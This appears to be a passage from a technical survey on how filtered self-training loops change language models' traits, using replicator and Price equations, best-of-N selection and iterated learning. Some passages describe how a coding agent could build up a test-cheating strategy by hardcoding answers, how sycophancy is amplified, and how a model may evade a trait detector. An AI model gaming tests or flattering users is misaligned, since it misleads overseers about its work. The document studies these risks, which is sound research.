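Training on model solutions that passed the answer check, rather than on human solutions, led the model to find several correct solutions to more problems but at least one to fewer problems. This loss isn't inevitable, since the same method with a different model raised pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, from 43.5% to 45.8% on the APPS programming problems.

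B-STaR itself adjusts the temperature and the reward threshold before every round. It tries several settings on a small set of problems (600 for MATH) and picks the ones with the highest average "balance score." For a problem with $n$ kept responses, of which $n'$ are correct and different from one another, the score is

$$\min\left(\frac{n'}{n^*}, 1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n}$$

where $n^*$ is a target number. With a target of ten, keeping just two responses, both correct, scores 0.2. Keeping 64, of which 16 are correct and distinct, scores 0.25, and keeping ten good ones scores 1. The chosen temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 by the fifth. Early on, the weak model needed a low temperature to get answers right. Later it needed a higher one to keep them varied. Adjusting only the temperature gave a pass@1 of 25.0%, and adjusting only the threshold gave 24.6%.

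Singh and colleagues found no loss in their largest model, which, after ReST-EM, beat the base model at every number of attempts they plotted. They capped the number of solutions per problem and restarted from the original weights each round. They did not test whether these choices, which plausibly protect variety, explain the result.

Training only on correct outputs can also make a model overconfident, though the evidence is mixed. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) asked models whether their own answers were right and compared the models' confidence with their accuracy. After STaR training, the average gap grew from 0.093 to 0.273 for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, but shrank slightly for one with 8 billion and barely changed for three Llama models.

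### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

If a trained model solves a problem that the base model usually fails, it may have learned something new, or it may just have become more likely to produce a solution that the base model already produced occasionally. Researchers call the second possibility sharpening, and since 2025 they have debated which of the two describes reinforcement learning with an answer checker. Most of the experiments use GRPO or similar algorithms, so they are only indirect evidence about filtered fine-tuning, but both methods depend on what the model samples.

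Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for sharpening. They compared base and trained models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were better with few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them. In one controlled run, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems:

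| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once. A version of it that other researchers had trained solved 19 of those 23 and no others. With so many attempts, a model could reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs, by contrast, raised the pass@k curve at every number of attempts. Those outputs bring in outside variation, which a model learning from its own samples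 doesn't get.

One reply was that the training had been too short. The main example of longer training was ProRL, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL's models with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Chance alone would make gains and losses about equal, so the net loss looks real. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model got 96% right on the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a few other puzzles, ProRL stayed ahead however many attempts the base model had.

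Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what the fall means. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is already $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it can still narrow the model's outputs. In their runs, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but more became unsolvable, which hid the gain.

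When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight samples had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. These updates could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can't learn from such failures, because its filter would discard every sample.

The clearest example of a new ability comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wrote puzzles in an invented programming language and gave them to a 4-billion-parameter model, which solved none in 128 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and after about 100 steps switched back to pass/fail. For roughly 450 more steps, the model solved under 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it ended at 100% on the test puzzles. Training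 with partial credit had led the model to produce occasional complete solutions, which the pass/fail reward could then select.

Long tasks offer another route to new abilities, because the chances of success at each step multiply. If a task has 40 steps and a model gets each right 70% of the time, it completes the task about once in 1.6 million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 13% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains new abilities as the result of the model becoming more reliable at steps it could already do.

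Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a related pattern in agents. On four benchmarks, trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. On the two benchmarks where Zhu and colleagues could score single actions, the trained agents' actions were no better on average than the base models', but the trained agents recovered from mistakes more often. The base models assigned fairly high probability to each of the trained agents' actions but extremely low probability to the whole sequence. Some of that gap must reflect wording rather than strategy, since the calculation covers every token the agents wrote.

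Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "new." *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that any text has some probability under any model, so the practical question is what a model can find with a limited number of samples. Sharpening explains most of the gains on short problems with a single answer, but it doesn't describe the results on Sun and colleagues' puzzles well, or perhaps those on long agent tasks. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so results could differ for larger models.

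### Traits that are absent at the start

If training only sharpens what the base model already does, an unwanted trait that the base model never shows will stay absent. Developers could then find the unwanted traits that training might amplify by sampling the base model heavily. Even a rewarded trait might fail to spread if it started very rare. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), a model trained on physics problems learned all ten of the mechanisms it had got right more than 10% of the time before training, but only 6 of the 32 it had got right less than 0.5% of the time. More training did not help.

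If training can also build abilities in stages, sampling the base model isn't enough to show what training could produce. A coding agent might never cheat by hardcoding the expected answer to every test, but it might sometimes open the test file and sometimes write a special case for one awkward input. If the filter gives credit for each test passed, both habits could spread, and later samples could combine them into the full cheat. With a strict pass/fail filter, these partial cheats would get no credit unless the rest of the program worked.

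Checking the model between rounds would help, but a low rate in one check is only weak evidence that the rate will stay low. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the successful strategy stayed below 1% for hundreds of steps before it became dominant.

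## What filtering does to the frequency of a trait

Once a trait appears in a model's samples, its spread depends on how often outputs with the trait pass the filter compared with the model's other outputs. This is easiest to calculate for an ideal learner, a model that reproduces the kept outputs in exactly the proportions in which they occur in its training data. Real models copy less perfectly, but the ideal case isolates the filter's effect.

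### The replicator equation

Let $p_t(y)$ be the probability that the model writes output $y$ in round $t$, and let $f(y)$ be the probability that the filter keeps it. With an answer checker, $f(y)$ is 0 or 1. With a person or a judge model, $f(y)$ can lie between 0 and 1, because they may accept an answer one time and reject it another.

The chance that a sample is $y$ and passes is $p_t(y)f(y)$. The chance that a sample passes at all is the average pass rate:

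$$\bar f_t = \sum_y p_t(y)\, f(y)$$

Dividing one by the other gives the share of $y$ among the kept outputs. An ideal learner takes this share as its new probability:

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\,\frac{f(y)}{\bar f_t}$$

Biologists call this the replicator equation. An output becomes more common if its pass rate is above the average and less common if it is below. The average rises as successful outputs spread, so an output can become more common in early rounds and less common later. An output with probability zero stays at zero.

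The E-step of ReST-EM has the same form, with the reward in place of the pass rate. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, point out that reinforcement learning over a fixed set of actions also approximates replicator dynamics. Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes a similar update for choosing pre-training documents but has not tested it. A model would compare documents in pairs, and developers would multiply each document's weight by the fraction of comparisons it wins.

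To follow a trait, add up the probabilities of all the outputs that have it. Call their share $s_t$, their pass rate $a$, and the pass rate of all other outputs $b$. The average pass rate cancels out of the odds:

$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

So only the ratio of the two pass rates affects how filtering changes a trait's frequency. If outputs with the trait pass 6% of the time and other outputs pass 5% of the time, the trait spreads as fast as it would if the rates were 60% and 50%.

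### A trait that passes slightly more often

Suppose 10% of a model's answers begin by praising the question. The filter keeps 60% of these answers and 50% of the rest. Out of 1,000 answers, it keeps 60 of the 100 with praise and 450 of the 900 without, so praise appears in 60 of 510 training texts, or 11.8%. The odds of praise start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of 1.2 every round.

| Round | Share with praise, filtered outputs only | Share with praise, half the data from the original model |
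|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 21.7% | 11.9% |
| 10 | 40.8% | 12.1% |
| 20 | 81.0% | 12.1% |

The share rises by less than 2 percentage points in the first round but by about 4.5 points a round when it is near one half. A developer who compared only the first two models could easily dismiss the difference.

In the right-hand column, half of each round's training data are unfiltered outputs of the original model. Praise then settles where the filter's push and the pull of the old data balance:

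$$s = \tfrac12(0.10) + \tfrac12\cdot\frac{0.6\,s}{0.5+0.1\,s}$$

The share of answers with praise settles at 12.1%. Mixing in old data limits the increase much less when selection is strong. If answers with praise passed the filter 60% of the time and others only 20%, the share would settle at 37%.

The table makes the strong assumption that the pass rates stay at 60% and 50% in every round. If the filter were a strict answer checker and the problems never changed, an ideal learner would give only correct answers after one round. Every output would then pass, so the frequency of praise would stay at 11.8% in all later rounds.

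For growth to continue, some outputs must keep failing. They may fail because the judge is inconsistent, or because each round brings new problems that the model hasn't mastered. Real loops improve gradually, so they fall between one round of selection and the endless selection in the table. As a model gets better, the ratio of pass rates usually shrinks. If 96% of outputs with praise passed and 95% of those without it did, the odds of praise would grow by only 1% a round. Selection by a ranking filter such as RAFT's doesn't weaken in this way.

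Pass rates can also depend on how common an output is. Some developers train models on problems without known answers by rewarding whichever answer most of the samples agree on. If an answer's pass rate equals its own share, the replicator equation squares every share and rescales them to sum to 100%, so the most common answer eventually takes over, even if it is wrong. Three answers at 40%, 35% and 25% move to 46%, 36% and 18% after one round, and to 73%, 25% and 2% after three.

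Hwang and Hwang prove a similar result for reinforcement learning on a single problem. They add a term that pulls the model toward giving all answers equal probability, which acts like mutation. With ten possible answers and a coefficient below 0.1 on this term, almost every run settles on the answer that started with the highest probability. Above about 0.28, the probabilities always even out, and in between the result depends on the starting probabilities. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, a bonus for rare answers prevented the collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, but it lowered pass@1.

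### The Price equation

The biologist George Price published a more general formula in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. It applies to any measurable trait, such as the number of words in an answer, and it allows for imperfect copying.

Let $z(y)$ be the amount of the trait in output $y$, and let $z'(y)$ be the average amount in the new outputs that derive from $y$. Write $w(y) = f(y)/\bar f_t$ for the relative pass rate, which always averages 1. The average of the trait before the round is $\sum_y p_t(y)z(y)$, and afterwards it is $\sum_y p_t(y)w(y)z'(y)$. Subtracting the old average from the new one, then adding and subtracting $\sum_y p_t(y)w(y)z(y)$, gives

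$$\Delta \bar z = \Big[\sum_y p_t(y)w(y)z(y) - \sum_y p_t(y)z(y)\Big] + \sum_y p_t(y)w(y)\big(z'(y)-z(y)\big)$$

Because $w$ averages 1, the bracket is the covariance of $w$ and $z$. The result is the Price equation:

$$\Delta \bar z = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[w\,(z'-z)\big]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

The selection term is positive when outputs with more of the trait pass the filter more often. The transmission term covers changes that happen in copying, after filtering. Frank (2017), in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, illustrates the distinction with modes of transport. The share of people who travel by train can change between generations because mothers who take the train have more children than other mothers, or because children travel differently from their mothers.

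For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the selection term is

$$\frac{s_t(1-s_t)(a-b)}{\bar f_t}$$

In the example this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.51, or 0.0176, so the share should rise from 10% to 11.76%, which agrees with the count of 60 in 510. Because of the factor $s_t(1-s_t)$, growth is slow at first, fastest when the share is near one half, and slow again at the end. An ideal learner has a transmission term of zero. If the new model instead left out the praise in 15% of the cases where it should have copied it, the loss would exactly cancel the first round's gain.

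The pass rate itself can play the part of the trait. With perfect copying, the formula then becomes Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives in this way:

$$\Delta \bar f = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f}$$

When copying is exact, the average pass rate can't fall, and it rises fastest when outputs differ most in how often they pass. In the example it rises only from 51% to 51.2%, while praise becomes nearly a fifth more common. Harris shows that changes introduced by copying can lower the average by more than selection raises it.

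Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the equation to put natural selection and machine learning into one form:

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

Here $\theta$ is a trait in biology and a parameter, such as a network's weights, in machine learning. The force $\mathbf{f}$ (a vector, unrelated to the pass rate) is the slope of success against the trait. The metric $\mathbf{M}$ rescales the step, and in a population it is the amount of variation. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ contains changes that don't come from selection, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is noise. For the answers with praise, the force is the difference between the relative pass rates, 1.176 − 0.980 = 0.196, and the metric is the variance, 0.09. Their product is 0.0176 again.

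If the population narrows to a single set of weights, the slope becomes a gradient. Frank can then write gradient descent, Newton's method and Adam (which is used to train many language models) in the same form, with momentum counted as bias. This connection follows from definitions. Frank describes the law as a way of dividing change into parts, so the fit is no evidence that training resembles evolution in any other way.

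The equation can still help explain a training run after the fact. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied it to GRPO, taking $w$ to be an output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Prompts included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or were left out of training, suggestions in the test had almost no effect by the end. Presumably copying increased the reward only when the suggestions were more reliable than the model's own arithmetic. The summed selection terms came within 0.033 of the measured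 change in every condition.

### Choosing the best of several samples, round after round

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a filter that picks one output from several. Its motivating example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each prompt. Users choose one to enlarge, and the enlarged pictures have ended up in a public dataset that developers could use to train later models.

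In their model, each choice starts with $K$ independent samples $x_1,\dots,x_K$. A reward $r$ scores them, and the chooser picks sample $x_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^K e^{r(x_j)}}$$

Higher-scoring samples are likelier to win but don't always do so. An ideal learner trains on the winners, which changes the probability of each output to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K}{1+\sum_{j=2}^{K} e^{r(x_j)-r(x)}}\right]$$

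The expectation, an average over the $K-1$ rival samples $x_2,\dots,x_K$, acts as the relative pass rate. It can't exceed $K$, the value for an output that always wins. As $K$ grows, it approaches $e^{r(x)}$ divided by the average of $e^{r}$, which gives the replicator equation with $e^{r(x)}$ as the pass rate.

Suppose praise multiplies $e^{r}$ by 1.2 and nothing else affects the score. Choosing between two samples then raises the share of outputs that contain praise from 10% to 10.8%. Choosing among four raises it to 11.3%, and the share approaches 11.8% as the number of samples, $K$, becomes very large. Selection is weaker in small groups because the chooser has fewer alternatives to reject.

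Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the original model can reach. This is close to Fisher's theorem, with a correction for the size of the group. The variance shrinks to zero over many rounds, and the loop ends with only the best-scoring outputs left, in their original proportions to one another. A trait's final share is therefore its share among the top-scoring outputs of the original model. A trait that is common among good outputs but absent from the very best ones would spread for a while and then vanish.

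They also connect the loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which commonly maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

The solution is proportional to $p_0(x)e^{r(x)/\beta}$. With very large $K$, each round of the loop multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales them, so $t$ rounds give a distribution proportional to $p_0(x)e^{t\,r(x)}$. The two distributions are equal when $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds of picking winners give the same result as one optimization with a penalty of 0.1, and twenty rounds correspond to a penalty of 0.05. Running more rounds therefore lets the model move further from the original, even if nobody changes any setting.

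These results assume that the learner has unlimited data and can fit any distribution exactly. They also assume that the reward stays the same in every round and has an upper limit that the original model can at least approach. Convergence to the best-scoring outputs in their original proportions also requires that the original model sometimes produces outputs with the maximum reward.

#### Adding reference data

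The loop behaves differently when each round also includes data from a fixed reference, either real data or samples from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues use $\lambda$ for the ratio of chosen samples to reference data, so $\lambda = 1$ is an even mix. If the loop starts at the reference distribution, the average of $e^{r}$ stays above its starting value by at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^3}\cdot\frac{(K-1)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}(e^{r})}{K\,e^{r_*}}$$

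The model also stays close to the reference, provided that $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le -\log\big(1-\lambda(K-1)\big)$$

The condition requires the chosen samples to make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, which is half for pairs and about 3% for groups of 32. The bound is conservative. In the praise example, an equal mix keeps the share near 12% even as $K$ approaches infinity, where the condition cannot hold.

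#### The experiment on CIFAR-10

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and frogs. They trained an image generator on the 50,000 real training images. In each round it produced 50,000 new images, the selection step kept 2,500, and the generator trained on those. A separate image classifier supplied the reward.

When the reward was the classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class, the proportions of the ten classes still grew increasingly unequal. The designers had not favoured any class, but the classifier was more confident about some than others. Three independent runs gave similar results.

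When the training data contained one chosen image for every two real ones, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off. Adding real data therefore prevented most of the class imbalance while keeping some of the intended increase in reward. The test covered images generated without prompts, so the effect could be larger or smaller for text.

### Selection within a prompt and between prompts

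The analysis so far treats all outputs as one population, but a language model answers many different prompts. A trait can become more common in the training data because it helps outputs pass the filter on each prompt, or because it was already more common in answers to easy prompts, which supply more of the kept outputs because most of their answers pass.

Suppose a model samples 100 answers to an easy problem and 100 to a hard one. Long answers pass the filter more often than short ones on both problems, but the model writes most of its long answers for the hard problem.

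| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers among all samples | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Pass rate of long answers | 90% | 20% | |
| Pass rate of short answers | 80% | 10% | |
| Long answers among kept samples | 9 of 81 | 10 of 15 | 19 of 96 (20%) |
| Long answers with at most 15 kept per problem | 1.7 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 11.7 of 30 (39%) |

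Without a cap, the share of long answers falls from 30% to 20%, even though long answers have an advantage on each problem. With a cap of 15, their share rises to 39%.

The selection term of the Price equation splits into two parts that account for the difference:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = \frac{1}{\bar f}\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(f,z\mid x)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\bar f(x),\bar z(x)\big)}_{\text{between prompts}}\Big)$$

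Here $\bar f(x)$ and $\bar z(x)$ are the average pass rate and the average amount of the trait on prompt $x$. In the table, selection within prompts adds about 4 points to the share of long answers, and selection between prompts removes about 14.

A cap removes the between-prompt part only if every prompt has enough passing solutions to reach it. With ReST-EM's settings for mathematics (32 samples, at most ten kept), problems with a pass rate below about 31% usually have too few. The hard problem above would supply only about five solutions, and long answers would make up about 29% of the kept data, almost the same as before filtering. The imbalance can be much larger in practice. In Chaudhry's experiment, hard problems supplied only 7% of the kept solutions.

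The effect on the model depends on how it generalizes. Real models partly treat each prompt separately and partly pick up general habits from their training set. An ideal learner does only the first, so it would write long answers one time in nine on the easy problem and two times in three on the hard one, or 39% of the time overall, whether or not the developers had capped the data. A model that picks up general habits would be influenced by the pooled figure of 20% instead.

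Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied filtering in a network small enough for exact calculation. It answered 64 multiplication problems, and a checker accepted certain wrong answers as well as the right ones. Under pure filtering, the balance of right and wrong among the accepted answers stayed the same on every problem. The pooled share of wrong answers still rose by 5.7 percentage points, because problems count for more in the pool as their pass rates rise. Anyone who tracked only the pooled share could mistake this rise for a change in the balance on individual problems.

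They then trained a single network on all 64 problems with reinforcement learning, so that what it learned on one problem affected the others. At the start, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted answers on an average problem. When each accepted wrong answer counted as correct on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5%, because that answer was penalized on all the others. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0% on average, though individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems on which the same wrong answer was accepted no longer mattered. Filtered fine-tuning doesn't directly penalize failures, so it would probably push the share down less.

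### Testing a trait before training

The selection term depends only on the current model and the filter, so developers can estimate it before training. They sample several outputs for each prompt, run the filter, and label the trait in both the kept and the discarded outputs. Then they compare the pass rates of outputs with and without the trait on the same prompt, and check separately whether the trait is more common on easy prompts. They need the discarded outputs because the kept outputs alone don't show whether filtering made the trait more or less common. For example, a trait that appears in 30% of the kept outputs may have appeared in 40% of the samples.

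With about 2,400 independent samples, the ten-point difference in pass rate in the running example would be three standard errors from zero. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 100 times as many. But such a small difference would also change the trait's frequency slowly. If outputs with the trait passed 51% of the time and others passed 50%, the trait would grow only from 10% to 12% of outputs in ten rounds.

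Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested this kind of prediction on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt containing a mistake, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On about 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had an ordinary model write $N$ responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As $N$ increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. They did not train a model on the selected responses, so the experiment covers only the selection step.

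Their theory also shows where average scores can mislead. If $U(y)$ is the fraction of the model's responses that score no higher than $y$, then keeping the best of $N$ changes the frequency of a trait by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(z(y),\,U(y)^{N-1}\big)$$

When $N$ is large, only the highest-scoring responses matter. Suppose 10% of responses have a trait. One in ten of these scores 10 points and the rest score 4, while every response without the trait scores 6, so the trait lowers the average score. Choosing the better of two responses cuts the trait's share to about 3%, but choosing the best of 32 raises it to about 27%. The test therefore has to use the same number of samples and selection rule as the real training run.

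Soubki and colleagues tested whether early correlations with reward predict the direction of change during training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and chose 15 features before training a 2-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with GRPO. The five features most positively correlated with reward generally became more active, the five most negatively correlated became less active, and the five uncorrelated features stayed near their starting levels overall. Most of the change happened in the first three to five of the 20 updates, although accuracy kept improving after that. The early correlations predicted the direction of the changes but not their size. Soubki and colleagues describe the Price equation as a method of accounting rather than a forecast.

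If the test finds that an unwanted trait has an advantage, the size of the correction needed can be calculated from the same numbers. In the running example, discarding one in six of the passing answers that contain praise would lower the effective pass rate for answers with praise from 60% to 50% and stop praise from becoming more common. Shapira and colleagues derive a corresponding penalty for reinforcement learning that holds sycophancy at its original level while changing the rest of the result as little as possible, but they have not tried it in training. Both corrections need a reliable detector for the trait, and a model under selection may learn to produce forms of the trait that the detector misses.

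The advantage can also change as the model changes, so one measurement at the start may not be enough. Repeating the measurement every round adds little work, because the loop already samples the outputs and runs the filter, which leaves only the trait to label.

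## What one round passes on to the next

A fine-tuned model copies its training data imperfectly. It acquires some traits of the kept outputs but not others, and it retains some behaviors of the model it started from.

### Kept data and trained weights

A restarted loop passes on only the kept outputs, while a continued loop also passes on the weights, which can carry side effects that never appear in the outputs. Suppose each round of training on algebra makes a model slightly worse at French. Over ten rounds, this damage can build up in a continued loop even if the data contains no French, whereas each model in a restarted loop has only one round of damage.

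The choice of loop also affects traits that do appear in the outputs. Take the model that praises the question in 10% of its answers, with a filter that keeps 60% of those answers and 50% of the rest. Suppose fine-tuning moves the model 80% of the way from its old habit to the share of praise in the training data, $k_t$. The new share is then

$$s_{t+1} = 0.2\,s_{\text{start}} + 0.8\,k_t$$

where $s_{\text{start}}$ is the share in the model that training starts from. In a restarted loop this is always the original model's 10%, and in a continued loop it is the previous round's share.

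| Round | Share with praise, restarted loop | Share with praise, continued loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| 10 | 19.6% | 32.7% |
| 20 | 22.7% | 67.6% |

Restarting pulls the share of praise back toward 10% in every round, so it levels off at about 24%, much as it does when developers mix the original model's outputs into the data. Nothing pulls the share back in the continued loop. Restarting limits a trait only because fine-tuning copies the data incompletely. If it copied the data perfectly, the two columns would be identical. Roe and colleagues found a similar contrast in preference training, where traits grew reliably only in continued loops.

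Singh and colleagues restarted each round of ReST-EM from the original weights to keep the model from overfitting to its training task. Compared with continuing from the previous round's weights, restarting made little difference on APPS but helped a great deal on HumanEval, the programming problems from outside the training data. The kept solutions were evidently enough to pass on the skill, and inheriting the weights too made it transfer less well. The comparison covered only one model and one training set, so it can't show how large this effect usually is.

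Outputs that pass the filter can also improve a different model. A smaller PaLM 2 model trained on a larger one's solutions outperformed the same small model trained on its own solutions.

Some traits pass through data in which no reader would notice them. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe experiments on "subliminal learning" in which researchers fine-tuned or prompted a model to prefer owls, then had it write unrelated data. A fresh copy of the original model came to prefer owls too after training on these data. The preference did not transfer when the two models came from different originals. In a restarted loop, every round trains the same original model, so reading the kept outputs may not reveal everything they pass on. Xie and Hu consider it an open question whether such traits last over several rounds.

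### What lowers copying fidelity

Xie and Hu list three sources of error when a model learns from generated data: the sample is finite, the model may be unable to represent the data's distribution exactly, and the training procedure may not find the best fit.

With $n$ kept texts, chance alone moves a trait's share by a typical amount of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

The filter in the praise example adds about 1.8 percentage points in the first round. With 100 training texts, chance typically moves the result by 3 points, which can easily hide or reverse that gain. With 10,000 texts, chance typically moves it by 0.3 points. Roe and colleagues found that a planted trait held roughly steady when each round used 250 or 1,000 outputs, and that with enough data it lasted for at least 20 rounds. With only a few dozen outputs per round, small changes in the setup could make the trait decay instead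 of grow.

If nothing replenishes the variation, drift eventually leaves only one variant. Xie and Hu report this for a language model that trains only on its own unfiltered outputs. The chance that an outcome takes over equals its starting probability, which is also the standard result for a gene under drift alone.

Sampling at low temperature acts like a second filter, distorting the data before training begins by favouring whatever is already common. Suppose a single token decides whether an answer opens with praise, and the model gives praise a probability of 10%. At temperature $\tau$, the odds against praise change from 9 to $9^{1/\tau}$. At 0.7, the setting in ReST-EM, they become 23 to 1, so only 4.2% of samples contain praise. The filter then multiplies the odds of praise by 1.2, but the temperature has already divided them by 2.6. In the next round's samples, drawn again at 0.7,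 praise would fall to about 1.4%. At the same temperature, a trait with a probability of 60% would appear in 64% of samples.

Short training leaves the new model closer to its starting point. In ReST-EM, each round of training continues only while the reward on a separate set of problems keeps improving. Training may therefore stop after the model has learned the skill but before it has fully picked up the style of the kept solutions. A trait that goes against a strong habit of the original model is especially likely to be inherited only weakly.

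### Why a chain of learners returns to its prior

Cognitive scientists study this pull of old habits as iterated learning, in which each learner learns from data that the previous learner produced. The idea comes from research on how languages change as they pass from speaker to speaker. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed a chain of learners who all start with the same prior, a probability $P(h)$ for each possible language $h$. After hearing data $d$, a learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

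$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

The learner then samples a language from the updated distribution and speaks it to the next learner. A learner needs little evidence to adopt a language with a high prior probability.

Griffiths and Kalish prove that the chance of a learner speaking a given language approaches its prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke. The key step is short. If the current speaker's language has distribution $P(h)$, the next learner adopts language $h'$ with probability

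$$\sum_d P(h' \mid d) \sum_h P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = \sum_d P(h' \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h')$$

so the prior reproduces itself. The chain moves toward it from any other starting point because the first speaker's data enter only once, while every learner applies the prior again.

In their example with two languages, speakers say "Gavagai!" at the sight of some objects and stay silent at others. Suppose languages A and B agree on half of all objects, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and the prior gives A 60% and B 40%. Each learner observes one object and one response. If the speaker uses B, there are three cases:

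- Half the time the languages agree about the object, so the learner has no evidence and picks A with probability 60%.
- In 47.5% of cases the response fits B better, and the learner picks A with probability 7%.
- In 2.5% of cases the speaker's mistake fits A better, and the learner picks A with probability 97%.

Altogether, the next learner speaks A with probability 36%. Repeating the calculation gives the chance of A further down the chain.

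| Learners after the first | Chance of A if the first spoke A | Chance of A if the first spoke B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 36% |
| 2 | 66% | 50% |
| 3 | 63% | 56% |
| 5 | 60% | 59% |

After five steps, almost no trace of the first speaker remains, unless the languages never agree and speakers never make mistakes. In that case, speakers pass each language on unchanged forever.

The outcome is different if each learner picks the most probable language instead of drawing one at random. Let $a$ be the share of objects on which the languages agree and $\varepsilon$ the error rate. The long-run chance of A is then

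$$\frac{a + (1-a)\,\varepsilon}{a + 2(1-a)\,\varepsilon}$$

which is 95% in the example. It would also be 95% if the prior for A were 51% or 90%. Learners that sample reproduce their prior, while learners that always choose the likeliest option can turn a slight preference into near-uniformity.

A restarted loop resembles the first kind of chain if fine-tuning works roughly like Bayesian learning, with the original model supplying the prior. Without a filter, a planted trait should then fade toward its level in the original model. In a continued loop, the starting point changes every round, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

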